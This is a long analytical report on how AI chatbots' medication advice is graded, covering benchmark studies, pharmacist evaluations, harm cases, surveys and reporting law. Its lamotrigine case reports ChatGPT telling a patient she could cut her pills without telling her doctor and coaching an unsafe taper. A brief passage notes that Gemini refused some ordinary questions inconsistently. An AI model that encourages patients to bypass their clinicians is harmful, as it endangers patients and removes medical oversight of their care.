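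Access to AI significantly improved scores, but many physicians used it little. Only 72 of the 101 sent the assistant any messages, averaging 1.8 per case in which they used it. Sending more messages was not associated with better scores. Physicians who used AI scored higher than those who did not, but this comparison is weaker because physicians chose whether to use it.

The assistant often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the assistant's. The physicians and GPT-5.4 therefore missed different things. This is some reason to let a model suggest items a rater may have missed, provided the rater checks each suggestion.

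The scores may exaggerate the benefit to patients. A physician who would naturally arrange a follow-up visit may not write it down, and an assistant that lists the visit can raise the score without changing the patient's care.

### From potential harm to real patients

No patient in NOHARM received a model's advice. Specialists rated an error as severe if they thought the advice could cause severe harm when followed as a complete plan. In practice, a doctor might notice the error, or the patient might escape harm by chance. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as real-world rates of harm.

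Klaus and MacCarthy write that GPT-5.5 gives potentially severely harmful health answers almost one time in ten. But the NOHARM team chose cases for their clinical significance, and in 37% of them doing nothing would risk severe harm. Everyday questions, such as what the usual dose of lisinopril is, are probably much less dangerous on average, although patients are also less able than doctors to spot a bad answer. Klaus and MacCarthy also describe the data as real interactions between physicians and language models, but the original consultations were between doctors, and the models answered reconstructed versions of them.

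All the cases came from one academic medical center, and they exclude hospital inpatients and simple primary care visits. Most of the specialists who rated them also work at academic medical centers. The team used reviewers from different institutions to reduce the influence of local habits, but a rural clinic without quick access to an allergist might reasonably choose a different plan.

Expert opinion is the final standard, and three specialists can share the same mistaken belief. Even unanimous ratings can go out of date, as with semaglutide and NAION, and someone then has to update the rubric.

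The results also changed considerably between versions of the paper. Llama 4 Maverick was statistically tied with the best models in the earlier version and came last in the latest. The rate for doing nothing rose from about 29% to 37%. Advice to do nothing is much the same in both versions, so the increase probably comes from changes in the rubrics or scoring. Wu and colleagues describe the trends and gaps between systems as robust even if absolute scores vary, which is hard to reconcile with Maverick's fall.

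NOHARM's biggest limitation for questions about side effects is that it grades only actions. If an answer recommended the right treatment but falsely stated that 2.5% of patients on lisinopril get a cough, the error would match no action in the rubric and would not lower the model's score.

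## Medication answers checked by pharmacists and pharmacologists

NOHARM grades only recommended actions. Pharmacists and clinical pharmacologists (doctors who specialize in medicines) have run smaller studies that also grade statements about side effects, doses and interactions. The results depend heavily on who graded the answers and what the graders compared them with.

### Hannover's drug information center

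Drug information centers answer health professionals' questions about medicines. At Hannover Medical School in Germany, physicians and pharmacists draft each answer and discuss it with a senior physician, who must authorize it before it goes out. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, estimate from experience, without formally timing the work, that an answer takes about 30 to 120 minutes. Half of the answers in their study were 77 words or shorter.

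The study used 70 consecutive questions that the center received between June and October 2023. All but two concerned a particular patient. About a third involved side effects, and 30% involved doses. The team entered each question into ChatGPT 3.5 exactly as the doctor had written it, in German and with unexplained abbreviations. Two residents in internal medicine and a specialist in clinical pharmacology then graded the center's and ChatGPT's answers side by side, without labels showing which was which.

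All three evaluators preferred the center's answer almost every time, in 68 to 70 of the 70 cases. They differed more in how often they found a factual error:

| Evaluator | Experience | Errors in the center's answers | Errors in ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 1 year | 4 of 70 (6%) | 32 of 70 (46%) |
| Resident | 4 years | 5 of 70 (7%) | 23 of 70 (33%) |
| Clinical pharmacologist | 23 years | 12 of 70 (17%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |

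Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that error detection reflected expertise. The specialist found the most errors, but the resident with four years' experience found fewer of ChatGPT's errors than the resident with one year. The study had only one person at each level, and the specialist differed from the residents in field as well as in years of experience. The result therefore supports having a clinical pharmacologist check drug answers more than it supports requiring a certain number of years in medicine.

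The specialist's lead was much larger for the center's answers. If all the specialist's verdicts were correct, the less experienced resident caught at most 32 of ChatGPT's 39 wrong answers (82%), but at most 4 of the center's 12 (33%). This is likely because the center's errors were harder to see. The evaluators counted some omissions as errors, and the three most serious errors another investigator picked from the center's answers were all omissions. In one, the center did not consider that ramipril, a close relative of lisinopril, can raise potassium to dangerous levels in a patient who also takes potassium.

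ChatGPT's worst errors were much cruder. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A doctor in the first year of practice should catch the insulin error, but noticing that an otherwise correct answer leaves out potassium takes more knowledge, or a list of what the answer should contain.

The specialist may not always have been right, though. The study describes no answer key, so an error was whatever an evaluator considered wrong. Evaluators agreed only weakly about errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486 (like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two raters). If the team calculated alpha over all 140 answers, two evaluators disagreed about roughly one answer in five, much like the physicians who graded HealthBench answers.

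The study hid the source of each answer, but the evaluators identified ChatGPT's answer in 209 of 210 attempts, perhaps because its answers were more than twice as long. The evaluators also co-wrote the study. Distrust of AI may therefore explain some of their preference for the center's answers, but one ChatGPT answer treated insulin as a painkiller, which is wrong whatever the evaluators thought of AI.

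A Danish study that Krichevsky and colleagues cite came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its evaluators rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers as equal to or better than physicians' answers for 39 of 49 questions from a similar service, and ChatGPT 4's for 48 of 49. Those evaluators were not independent, and they knew the source of each answer. The two studies also used different questions and languages, but a gap this large between two tests of the same model suggests that the choice of graders matters a great deal.

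### Where the 22% figure for severe harm comes from

In April 2023, Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, ten common patient questions about each of 50 widely prescribed medicines (*Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*). They compared the 500 answers with the patient information on drugs.com, a medicines website. A medical student graded every statement, and a clinical pharmacist and a physician reviewed the grades.

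The two main scores work like this:

completeness = reference statements that the answer covers / all statements in the reference

accuracy = (true statements + half of the partly true ones) / all statements that match the reference

Suppose the reference for lisinopril has four statements, covering the starting dose, the lower dose for patients on a diuretic, the risk of swelling and the danger in pregnancy. An answer gives the wrong starting dose, correctly warns about swelling, and adds that lisinopril often causes deafness. Its completeness is 50% because it covers two of the four topics, even though the dose is wrong. Its accuracy is also 50% because one of those two statements is correct. The statement about deafness isn't counted because it matches nothing in the reference, so a chatbot could invent any number of side effects without lowering either score, provided the reference didn't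 cover the same topics.

Copilot's median score was 100% for both measures, but its scores averaged 77% for completeness and 89% for accuracy. The medians make the answers look better than they were because the typical question had only one statement in the reference, so its answer could only be 0% or 100% complete. Of the answers the team could check, 26% contained at least one statement that did not fully match the reference.

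Scores also varied widely between questions. Median completeness was only 20% for the question about what patients should consider when taking the medicine. Median accuracy was lowest, at 50%, for the question about use in kidney failure. Copilot sometimes answered the wrong question here, for example by explaining how hydrochlorothiazide treats kidney failure instead of whether someone with kidney failure can take it. For metformin, it used outdated kidney function limits.

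Using Drugs.com as the reference probably helped Copilot. The site accounted for 26% of Copilot's citations, more than any other, so the test partly measured whether Copilot had found and copied the page the graders used.

The study's best-known figure, that 22% of answers could lead to death or severe harm, comes from only 20 of the 500 answers. Three of the study's authors picked these 20 because they had low accuracy or completeness or seemed to put patients at risk. Seven experts in medication safety then rated each answer, with access to official prescribing information and guidelines. Of their 140 ratings, 22% were for death or severe harm (95% confidence interval 10% to 40%) and 42% were for mild or moderate harm.

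The interval is wide because the number of answers was small, but it does not correct for how the authors chose them. If none of the other 480 answers could have caused severe harm, the rate for all 500 would be about 0.9%. The true rate was probably higher, since the authors could have missed dangerous answers, but the study provides no way to estimate it.

Andrikyan and colleagues state that the only experts who completed the survey were the study's seven authors, so the people who had picked the answers as possibly dangerous also rated how dangerous they were. Agreement among the seven was low, with an alpha of about 0.2. They rated how severe a harm could be separately from how likely it was, and gave a high likelihood in only 3% of ratings.

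BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, repeated the 22% figure in an October 2024 press release. It explained that the figure came from 20 weak or risky answers but left out the confidence interval. Quoting the figure without saying how the answers were selected presents a rating of the worst answers as an estimate for all of them.

The experts' ratings were still useful because an answer can be harmful without being false. When asked about interactions with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, Copilot replied that 295 drugs interact with it and that some interactions can be life-threatening. A grader checking this answer against the reference might find no errors, but it lists no drugs to avoid and could frighten a patient into stopping the medicine.

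The Hannover and Copilot studies both tested chatbots from 2023, which companies have since replaced several times. The error rates are out of date, and the studies are now useful mainly for what they show about grading.

### Accurate but incomplete answers about cancer medicines

Much of the team behind the Copilot study later applied the same scoring to cancer medicines that patients take by mouth at home. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) chose one widely prescribed and one recently approved medicine from each of ten drug classes. They asked Copilot and Google's Gemini four questions about each medicine, on precautions, storage, side effects and interactions, and repeated every question three times. The answer key came from fact sheets that a university hospital gives its patients.

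| | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 93% | 98% |
| Median completeness | 61% | 74% |

The chatbots' answers were therefore mostly right but left out a good deal. Both chatbots did worst on precautions, where an omission could be dangerous. NOHARM found a similar pattern in advice to doctors.

Copilot's median completeness was 100% in the earlier study, but its lower score in the later one does not mean it got worse. The typical question now had four statements in the answer key instead of one, which made it harder for the same answer to score well, and the medicines were more complicated.

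The study also tested a feature that a hurried rater might rely on. At the time, Gemini could check its own answers against Google Search, highlighting passages in green if it found similar content and in orange if it found conflicting content or none. Of the passages that Sametinger and colleagues could compare with the fact sheets, 981 of the 985 green ones and all 185 orange ones were true, so the colors did not distinguish true passages from false ones. Nearly half of the highlighted passages went ungraded because the fact sheets contained nothing to compare them with.

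Gemini also refused to answer 9 of the 240 prompts, sometimes after answering the same question in another session. Testing each question only once would miss this inconsistency.

### Writing the answer key before seeing the answers

A Thai study comes closest to how a careful company might organize the grading. Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, selected 76 questions that people had posted online, four in each of 19 categories. Pharmacists wrote reference answers before querying the chatbots, so that a fluent but wrong chatbot answer could not influence them. They used compendia such as Micromedex and Lexicomp, official product information and treatment guidelines, and searched the research literature when those sources were not enough.

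Two pharmacists then independently graded each chatbot answer for correctness, completeness and risk. They settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. This lets graders go back to the sources and find out who was right, which a majority vote does not.

ChatGPT-4o's answers in Thai were accurate only about half the time. High-risk answers were rare, but each of the three chatbots gave one in the pregnancy and breastfeeding category. All three failed to mention that patients should use contraception while taking a particular medicine, an omission that could lead to fetal injury.

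The pharmacists also repeated one question from each category after 1, 7 and 14 days. The chatbots' answers stayed consistent, including the wrong ones, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

### OpenEvidence, wrong doses and misapplied research

The tools above serve the general public, but OpenEvidence, one of the clinical tools in the NOHARM comparison, is for clinicians. The company says almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it.

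A University of Wisconsin–Madison study found errors in pharmacy advice from OpenEvidence, an AI clinical tool, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). The tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. When the team asked about managing a miscarriage, OpenEvidence summarized research that didn't apply. The team combined a review of earlier research with specific questions about drug treatment, according to *Article of Interest* (2026) from WHSLA, a group of Wisconsin health librarians. Such questions can reveal the kinds of errors a tool makes, but not its general error rate.

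Checking for misapplied research takes longer than checking for a wrong number. The cited study is real and may say exactly what the answer reports, so a rater can catch the error only by comparing the patients in the study with the patient in the question. For example, an answer about lisinopril for high blood pressure could cite a trial in patients with heart failure, who normally start on a lower dose.

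Other 2026 studies found OpenEvidence more accurate than general chatbots. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes one by Ipema and colleagues, in which three pharmacists graded five chatbots on 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. OpenEvidence scored highest, with 17.8 points out of 25, followed by ChatGPT with 15.7. All five chatbots scored significantly lower than the pharmacists.

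The 25-point score combines completeness, lack of false information, supporting evidence, appropriateness and relevance. If these five parts count equally, an answer could get zero for lack of false information and still score 20, more than OpenEvidence's average. The total is reasonable for comparing tools, but a pharmacist can't use it to judge whether a particular dose is safe.

Pharmacy Times also describes a study by Surbaugh and Moeller that asked four tools about doses of long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence got 95% right and ChatGPT 40%. Most of the errors concerned what to do after a missed injection, when the right dose depends on the patient's situation. OpenEvidence made one error, which implies that there were about 20 questions, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Its lead over ChatGPT is too large to be chance, but it is weak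 evidence about their accuracy on other medicines.

Doximity, another company with a clinical tool, also tested doses. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports the company's findings that popular general models got doses wrong, some of them dangerously, and that its own dose verification tool did better. The research came out in October 2026 and is the most recent study here, but Doximity benefits from the result.

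An Australian study compared answers from Copilot and Gemini with those of specialist pharmacists at a medicines information service. The chatbots' answers were "typically suboptimal", less comprehensive and less accurate than the pharmacists', but most had a low risk of harming patients, according to Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots 'insufficient' source for meds info*. Colleagues had peer reviewed the pharmacists' answers, a high standard that a chatbot answer can fall well short of without endangering anyone. A company that used such answers as its answer key would need to grade harm separately, or it would penalize a missing detail as heavily as a tenfold overdose.

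### Small samples, different answer keys and old models

Most of these studies are large enough to reveal a big difference in quality but too small to measure rare, dangerous errors. The Hannover team calculated that it needed 67 questions to detect a medium-sized difference between ChatGPT and physicians. But if a chatbot gave a dangerous dose in one of every 200 answers, a 70-question test would miss the problem about 70% of the time, and a 500-question test would miss it about 8% of the time.

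Results for particular kinds of question are even less certain. The Thai study had only four questions per category, so a chatbot that answered all four correctly could still be wrong about half the time on similar questions. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications* covered only three medicines.

The studies also measured accuracy against different standards:

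| Study | Questions | Answer key | Answers collected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues | 70 | None described | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Andrikyan and colleagues | 500 | Patient information on drugs.com | April 2023 | October 2024 |
| Sametinger and colleagues | 80 | Hospital fact sheets | June 2024 | June 2026 |
| Pornwattanakavee and colleagues | 76 | Compendia, product information and guidelines | March 2025 | December 2025 |

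The 93% accuracy measured against hospital fact sheets isn't comparable to the 50% in the Thai study, because that study used different questions, a different language and a different definition of a correct answer. Compendia also have gaps and doubtful entries, so some apparent chatbot errors may be errors in the answer key.

Krichevsky and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT 4 answered 79% of clinical pharmacy questions correctly, compared with 66% for pharmacists. The questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was among the options and the study couldn't test whether a chatbot would leave out a warning when writing its own answer.

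Earlier research has the same weaknesses. Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, reviewed 14 journal studies published by January 2025. Ten graded what an AI tool wrote, and eight of those tested ChatGPT 3.5, alone or with other models. One study used a medical textbook as its answer key, another used Micromedex, and a third used a drug information center's answers.

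The review includes a hospital study that used 200 real questions to test a chatbot that drew its answers from Micromedex. Its answers were clinically correct but not always complete or safe, and ordinary drug databases did better on completeness, safety and usefulness. Good sources alone therefore did not guarantee a good answer, because the chatbot could leave out part of what they contained. This finding may also apply to newer models.

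These studies take so long to publish that their results don't cover the chatbots patients now use. The Hannover results appeared about two years after ChatGPT generated the answers, and two months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Sametinger and colleagues' results also took two years to appear, and even the Thai study's took nine months. Newer models probably make fewer crude mistakes, such as mistaking insulin for a painkiller, but none of these studies shows how often a current chatbot omits a precaution.

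Researchers could shorten the delay by reusing their questions and answer keys to test each new model as it comes out. Collecting the new answers would take only hours, but pharmacists would still have to grade them, or check a model grader's work, and update the key whenever a drug label changed.

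## Reports of harm after chatbot advice and who must collect them

The studies of medication answers measured how harmful an answer could be, usually without any patient acting on it. Evidence about people who acted on a chatbot's advice comes from case reports, lawsuits, surveys and journalism. This evidence has the same weaknesses as spontaneous reports about drugs, where a reviewer has to decide whether the drug caused the illness. With a chatbot, the reviewer also has to decide whether the answer caused the patient's decision.

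### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, describes a 60-year-old man who decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. The man, who had no psychiatric history, then went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

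The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. The laboratory's standard test can register bromide as chloride, so his chloride level appeared far too high even though he had been avoiding chloride.

The FDA's factors for linking a drug to a reaction can be applied to both steps, from the chatbot to the decision and from the bromide to the illness:

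| Factor | Did bromide cause the illness? | Did ChatGPT cause the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | Many, since bromide once contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions | Little to compare it with |
| Comparison group | None | None |
| Dose | An extremely high blood level | Unknown, because the doctors had no record of the conversation |
| Mechanism | Well known | Plausible, since he was looking for a substitute |
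| Timing | He fell ill during three months of use | He said he had consulted ChatGPT first |
| Stopping and restarting | He recovered after stopping and did not restart | Impossible to test |
| Related cases | Other bromide products cause the same illness | Other people have acted on chatbot advice |

The evidence that bromide caused the man's illness is strong. He also received fluids and an antipsychotic drug, which could explain some of his recovery, but he was still well two weeks after leaving hospital without the antipsychotic. He also had vitamin deficiencies, and a lack of vitamin B12 can itself cause psychiatric symptoms. On the Naranjo scale, the earlier reports, the timing, the recovery, the toxic blood level and the laboratory confirmation give 6 points. The question about other causes can lower the total to 5 or raise it to as much as 8, and any score in that range is rated "probable".

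The evidence against ChatGPT is weaker. The doctors inferred from the dates that the patient had used version 3.5 or 4.0, but they never saw the conversation. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors thought the answer had probably been about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

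This test makes his account believable, but the doctors may have worded their question differently from his. The man also had his own reasons for the experiment. He had studied nutrition in college, ate a very restrictive diet and distilled his own water. ChatGPT probably mentioned bromide, but it is less certain that it suggested eating it or that he would have avoided bromide otherwise, so "possible" is a fair rating of ChatGPT's role.

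Newer chatbots may no longer make this mistake. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots in October, and none repeated the error. He thought the remaining problem was omissions in the answers, which the pharmacists' studies had also found.

### A death with a complete chat log

A lawsuit from October 2026 concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, who died in February 2026 after tapering off lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. According to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, the newspaper obtained her full conversations with ChatGPT, more than 270,000 messages over three years. The bromide case lacks this kind of evidence.

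ChatGPT drew up a schedule that took a woman's medication from 400 mg a day to zero within weeks. After she had stopped, she asked whether she should start again or slow down, and it told her to stay at zero the next day. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which carries the New York Times report, also reports that doctors considered the plan unsafe. Earlier, when she asked about cutting antidepressant pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*.

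The link between the chatbot and her decision is therefore much stronger than in the bromide case. She might have stopped the drug anyway, since she worried about how her medicines affected her thinking, but ChatGPT supplied the schedule and encouraged her to continue with it.

The link between stopping the drug and her death is harder to establish. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Stopping a seizure drug can cause seizures, and the timing is consistent with that. But she sometimes had several seizures a day while she was still taking medication, and frequent seizures raise the risk of sudden death even in patients who keep taking their drugs. Her parents blame ChatGPT's advice, and no court has yet ruled on the claim. OpenAI responded that it had withdrawn the model she used and that newer ones are better.

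The US label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so a grader using the label could have approved this plan's schedule of several weeks. But the label's advice is for patients whose doctors have decided they should stop. The grader would also have needed to know that the patient had severe epilepsy and that her doctor had not agreed to the plan, and both facts could be thousands of messages away from the answer.

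### The Korean survey

In November 2026, news outlets reported that more than half of people who changed their prescriptions on AI advice suffered side effects. The figure comes from a survey by the Korea Consumer Agency, a public body. *AI가 큰 병 아니래서 버텼는데* (김, 2026), an article produced jointly with the agency, says the survey covered 500 adults who had used AI for information about medicines in the past year and had then bought or taken them. The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026) adds that the products included dietary supplements.

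Of the 500, 110 (22%) had stopped or changed a medicine because of AI information without consulting a professional. Of those 110, 56 reported that their illness got worse or that they had an abnormal reaction:

| What they reported | People | Share of the 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Any ill effect | 56 | 50.9% |
| Mild symptoms, such as heartburn or indigestion | 30 | 27.3% |
| A diagnosed setback in treatment | 21 | 19.1% |
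| A severe reaction that needed more treatment or medication | 16 | 14.5% |

The Korea Daily gives only percentages for the last three rows, but they match whole numbers of people out of 110. These numbers add up to more than 56, so some people must have reported more than one problem. The newspaper's headline, "Over Half Face Serious Side Effects", is wrong, because about one in seven reported a severe reaction.

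Even the correct figures can't give a rate for everyone who asks a chatbot about medicines, because the survey left out people who asked and then did nothing. Suppose 10,000 people ask. If 1,000 of them go on to buy or take something, and they resemble the people in the survey, 112 will change a prescription and report an ill effect, or 1.1% of those who asked. If 5,000 do, the figure is 5.6%, and the survey provides no way to tell which is closer to the true rate.

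The survey also had no comparison group. People stopped taking their tablets without asking a doctor long before chatbots existed, and many felt worse afterwards. To measure the effect of AI advice, the agency would need to compare its 110 people with similar patients who changed their medicines for other reasons. Some of the 56 may also have blamed the change for symptoms that had another cause. But a survey like this also misses anyone who died or was too ill to answer. 김 writes that such side effects are rising sharply, but a single survey can't show a trend.

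The survey is better evidence that people act on chatbot answers without having them checked. Only 30% had asked a doctor or pharmacist before buying a medicine, and 26.6% had delayed or skipped a hospital visit because they trusted the AI. The agency also tested four chatbots. ChatGPT and Perplexity gave medical information based on symptoms alone, without asking about age, existing illnesses or current medicines. Missing context of this kind divided the physicians who graded HealthBench answers.

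### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

People can also get AI health advice from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation in which health experts identified errors in these summaries. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists called the opposite of standard advice, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The specialists said this advice could increase patients' risk of dying, presumably because many people with this cancer struggle to keep up their weight.

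Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that its summaries are broadly accurate and link to reputable sources, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Within days, however, it had removed some of the summaries, including false information about liver function tests that experts had called "dangerous" and "alarming", according to Gregory (2026) in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*.

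Google and the Guardian could both be right. If 999 out of 1,000 health summaries were sound, "broadly accurate" would be fair, but ten million summaries would still include 10,000 bad ones. The Guardian looked for errors, so its examples don't show how common they are. Google could estimate the error rate by having specialists grade a random sample, and then publish the result. The examples also show only that some answers were wrong, not that anyone was injured. To show an injury, someone would have to find a patient who read the summary, ate less fat and became worse because of it.

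Google also said that its summaries tell people when to seek expert advice. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that, in a later dispute, Google did not deny that its disclaimers are missing when users first see medical advice, or that they appear below the summary in smaller, lighter type. A warning there does little to help someone who reads only the first few lines.

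### When US law treats software as a medical device

The doctors chose to publish the bromide case, but nobody had to report it to a regulator as harm from a chatbot. Whether a company must report such harm depends largely on whether its product counts as a medical device. Under US law, that depends on what the company intends the product for, and software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a device.

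Congress created an exemption in 2016 for some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA explained how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document from January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
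- It supports a health professional's decision.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Patients are not health professionals, so software that makes recommendations to them can't use this exemption. CITI Program, which trains people in research compliance, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". The FDA can still choose not to enforce device rules for software it considers low-risk.

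The FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the law firm Covington wrote in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Another law firm, Cooley, also called the updates "incremental" in the title of its analysis, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The statute sets the four criteria, so the FDA can't remove them through guidance.

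General chatbots don't fit well into this scheme. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This disclaimer supports the argument that ChatGPT is not a medical device but doesn't settle the question, because the FDA can also consider how a company advertises a product. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI offers specifically for health questions.

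The same advice about a lisinopril dose could therefore fall under different rules:

| Product | Likely status | Must the company report a death under device rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that shows doctors the basis for its advice | Exempt if it meets all four criteria | No |
| An app that a company sells to patients for adjusting their doses | Medical device | Yes |
| A general chatbot with a medical disclaimer | Probably not a device, though its marketing could change this | Probably not |

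The general chatbot's maker probably has a weaker duty to collect reports of harm than the app's maker, even though the chatbot may reach far more patients and its users may have no doctor checking the answer.

### What device reporting would add

A device manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA after learning of information that reasonably suggests its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The manufacturer must also report certain malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt.

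"May have caused or contributed" is a low threshold, like the "some basis to believe" standard for listing a side effect on a drug label. If ChatGPT were a device, OpenAI would almost certainly have to report Wan's death once it learned of it. Her severe epilepsy would not excuse the company, because the advice could have contributed even if the illness did too. The bromide case would probably qualify as well, although the missing conversation would make it harder to investigate.

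Companies can only report harm they know about. Under the device rules, a manufacturer normally becomes aware of an event when one of its employees does. The conversations on OpenAI's servers may describe many injuries, but a message that no employee has read might not start the 30-day reporting period. Many users also never return to tell the chatbot what happened.

The existing drug reporting system would not fill this gap. A doctor could report that a patient had a seizure after stopping lamotrigine and mention ChatGPT in the description. But the FDA organizes these reports by drug, so ten deaths after similar advice about ten different drugs could look like ten unrelated events.

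### The European Union and US states

The EU's AI Act defines harm more broadly, counting as a serious incident any case in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health or certain other kinds of damage. Companies with high-risk systems must report these incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but many medical devices and systems for triaging emergency patients are. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

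Another part of the AI Act, more relevant to ChatGPT, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A death in Europe like Wan's could fall under this rule. A company might still argue that the patient's own decision broke the causal chain, although the word "indirectly" makes that argument harder. The law doesn't require the AI Office to publish each report, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

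US state laws on AI incidents mostly concern large-scale disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Wrong advice that killed 60 patients in 60 separate conversations would probably not meet that threshold. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a 72-hour deadline.

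Other state laws regulate how AI presents health information. One California law forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Another applies to clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Their messages must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, but they don't need the disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption gives a clinic a reason to have a licensed professional check an answer about lisinopril, but the law doesn't apply when the patient asks ChatGPT directly.

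None of these reporting duties requires a company to have a pharmacist check medication answers before patients see them.

### Voluntary collections

Without a general duty to report, most public records depend on volunteers and journalists. The AI Incident Database reprints the bromide case report, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used news coverage to log the AI Overviews errors in *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). Such collections preserve cases people might otherwise forget, but they favor dramatic ones that make the news, such as a man who poisoned himself and hallucinated. They often miss milder harm, such as a patient feeling dizzy after starting lisinopril at twice the recommended dose.

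In South Korea, an industry association supported by the media regulator asked the public to report risky AI answers and collected 376 reports between July and October 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *해열제 복용법 틀리고 추가 노출 권하고...생성형AI 위험제보 376건*. The reports covered many subjects, including sexual harassment and illegal acts, so not all were medical errors. One case involved wrong instructions for giving a child fever medicine. Expert advisers recommended that chatbots check a medicine's ingredients more carefully and put official guidance first in emergencies. Checking ingredients is sensible for fever medicines because two products with different names can contain the same drug.

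The association plans to send the cases and recommendations to the companies and ask for improvements. It also plans to share its analysis with the regulator. People can continue to submit reports through a permanent website, which works much like spontaneous reporting for drugs, except that the drug system also places legal duties on manufacturers. The bromide and lamotrigine cases suggest that such a website should first ask for a copy of the conversation.

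### The harm that chatbots prevent

A system that recorded only injuries would miss those that chatbot advice helped prevent. A patient whose tongue swells on lisinopril might go to the emergency department on a chatbot's advice and survive. Neither the patient nor the hospital has any reason to report this to a database. No reporting system described above counts prevented injuries, so the published cases can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

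The number of users makes this a serious objection. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). If the advice seriously harmed one in a million of them and saved two in a million from serious harm, it would cause 40 injuries a day and prevent 80, but a reporting system could record only the 40 it caused. There is some reason to expect benefits, since every model in the NOHARM test risked severe harm less often than doing nothing did. But the test cases came from doctors' written consultations, and a patient may describe the problem badly or ignore the advice.

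Still, this is a poor argument against collecting reports of harm. Spontaneous reports don't count the patients a drug has saved either, and regulators learn about benefits from trials instead. A chatbot trial could randomly give some patients access to a chatbot for questions about their medicines and the rest a pharmacist's leaflet, then compare hospital visits and missed doses. It would count injuries the advice prevented as well as those it caused, but it would need to be very large to detect a death as rare as Wan's.

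## Evidence, reviewers and time for one medication answer

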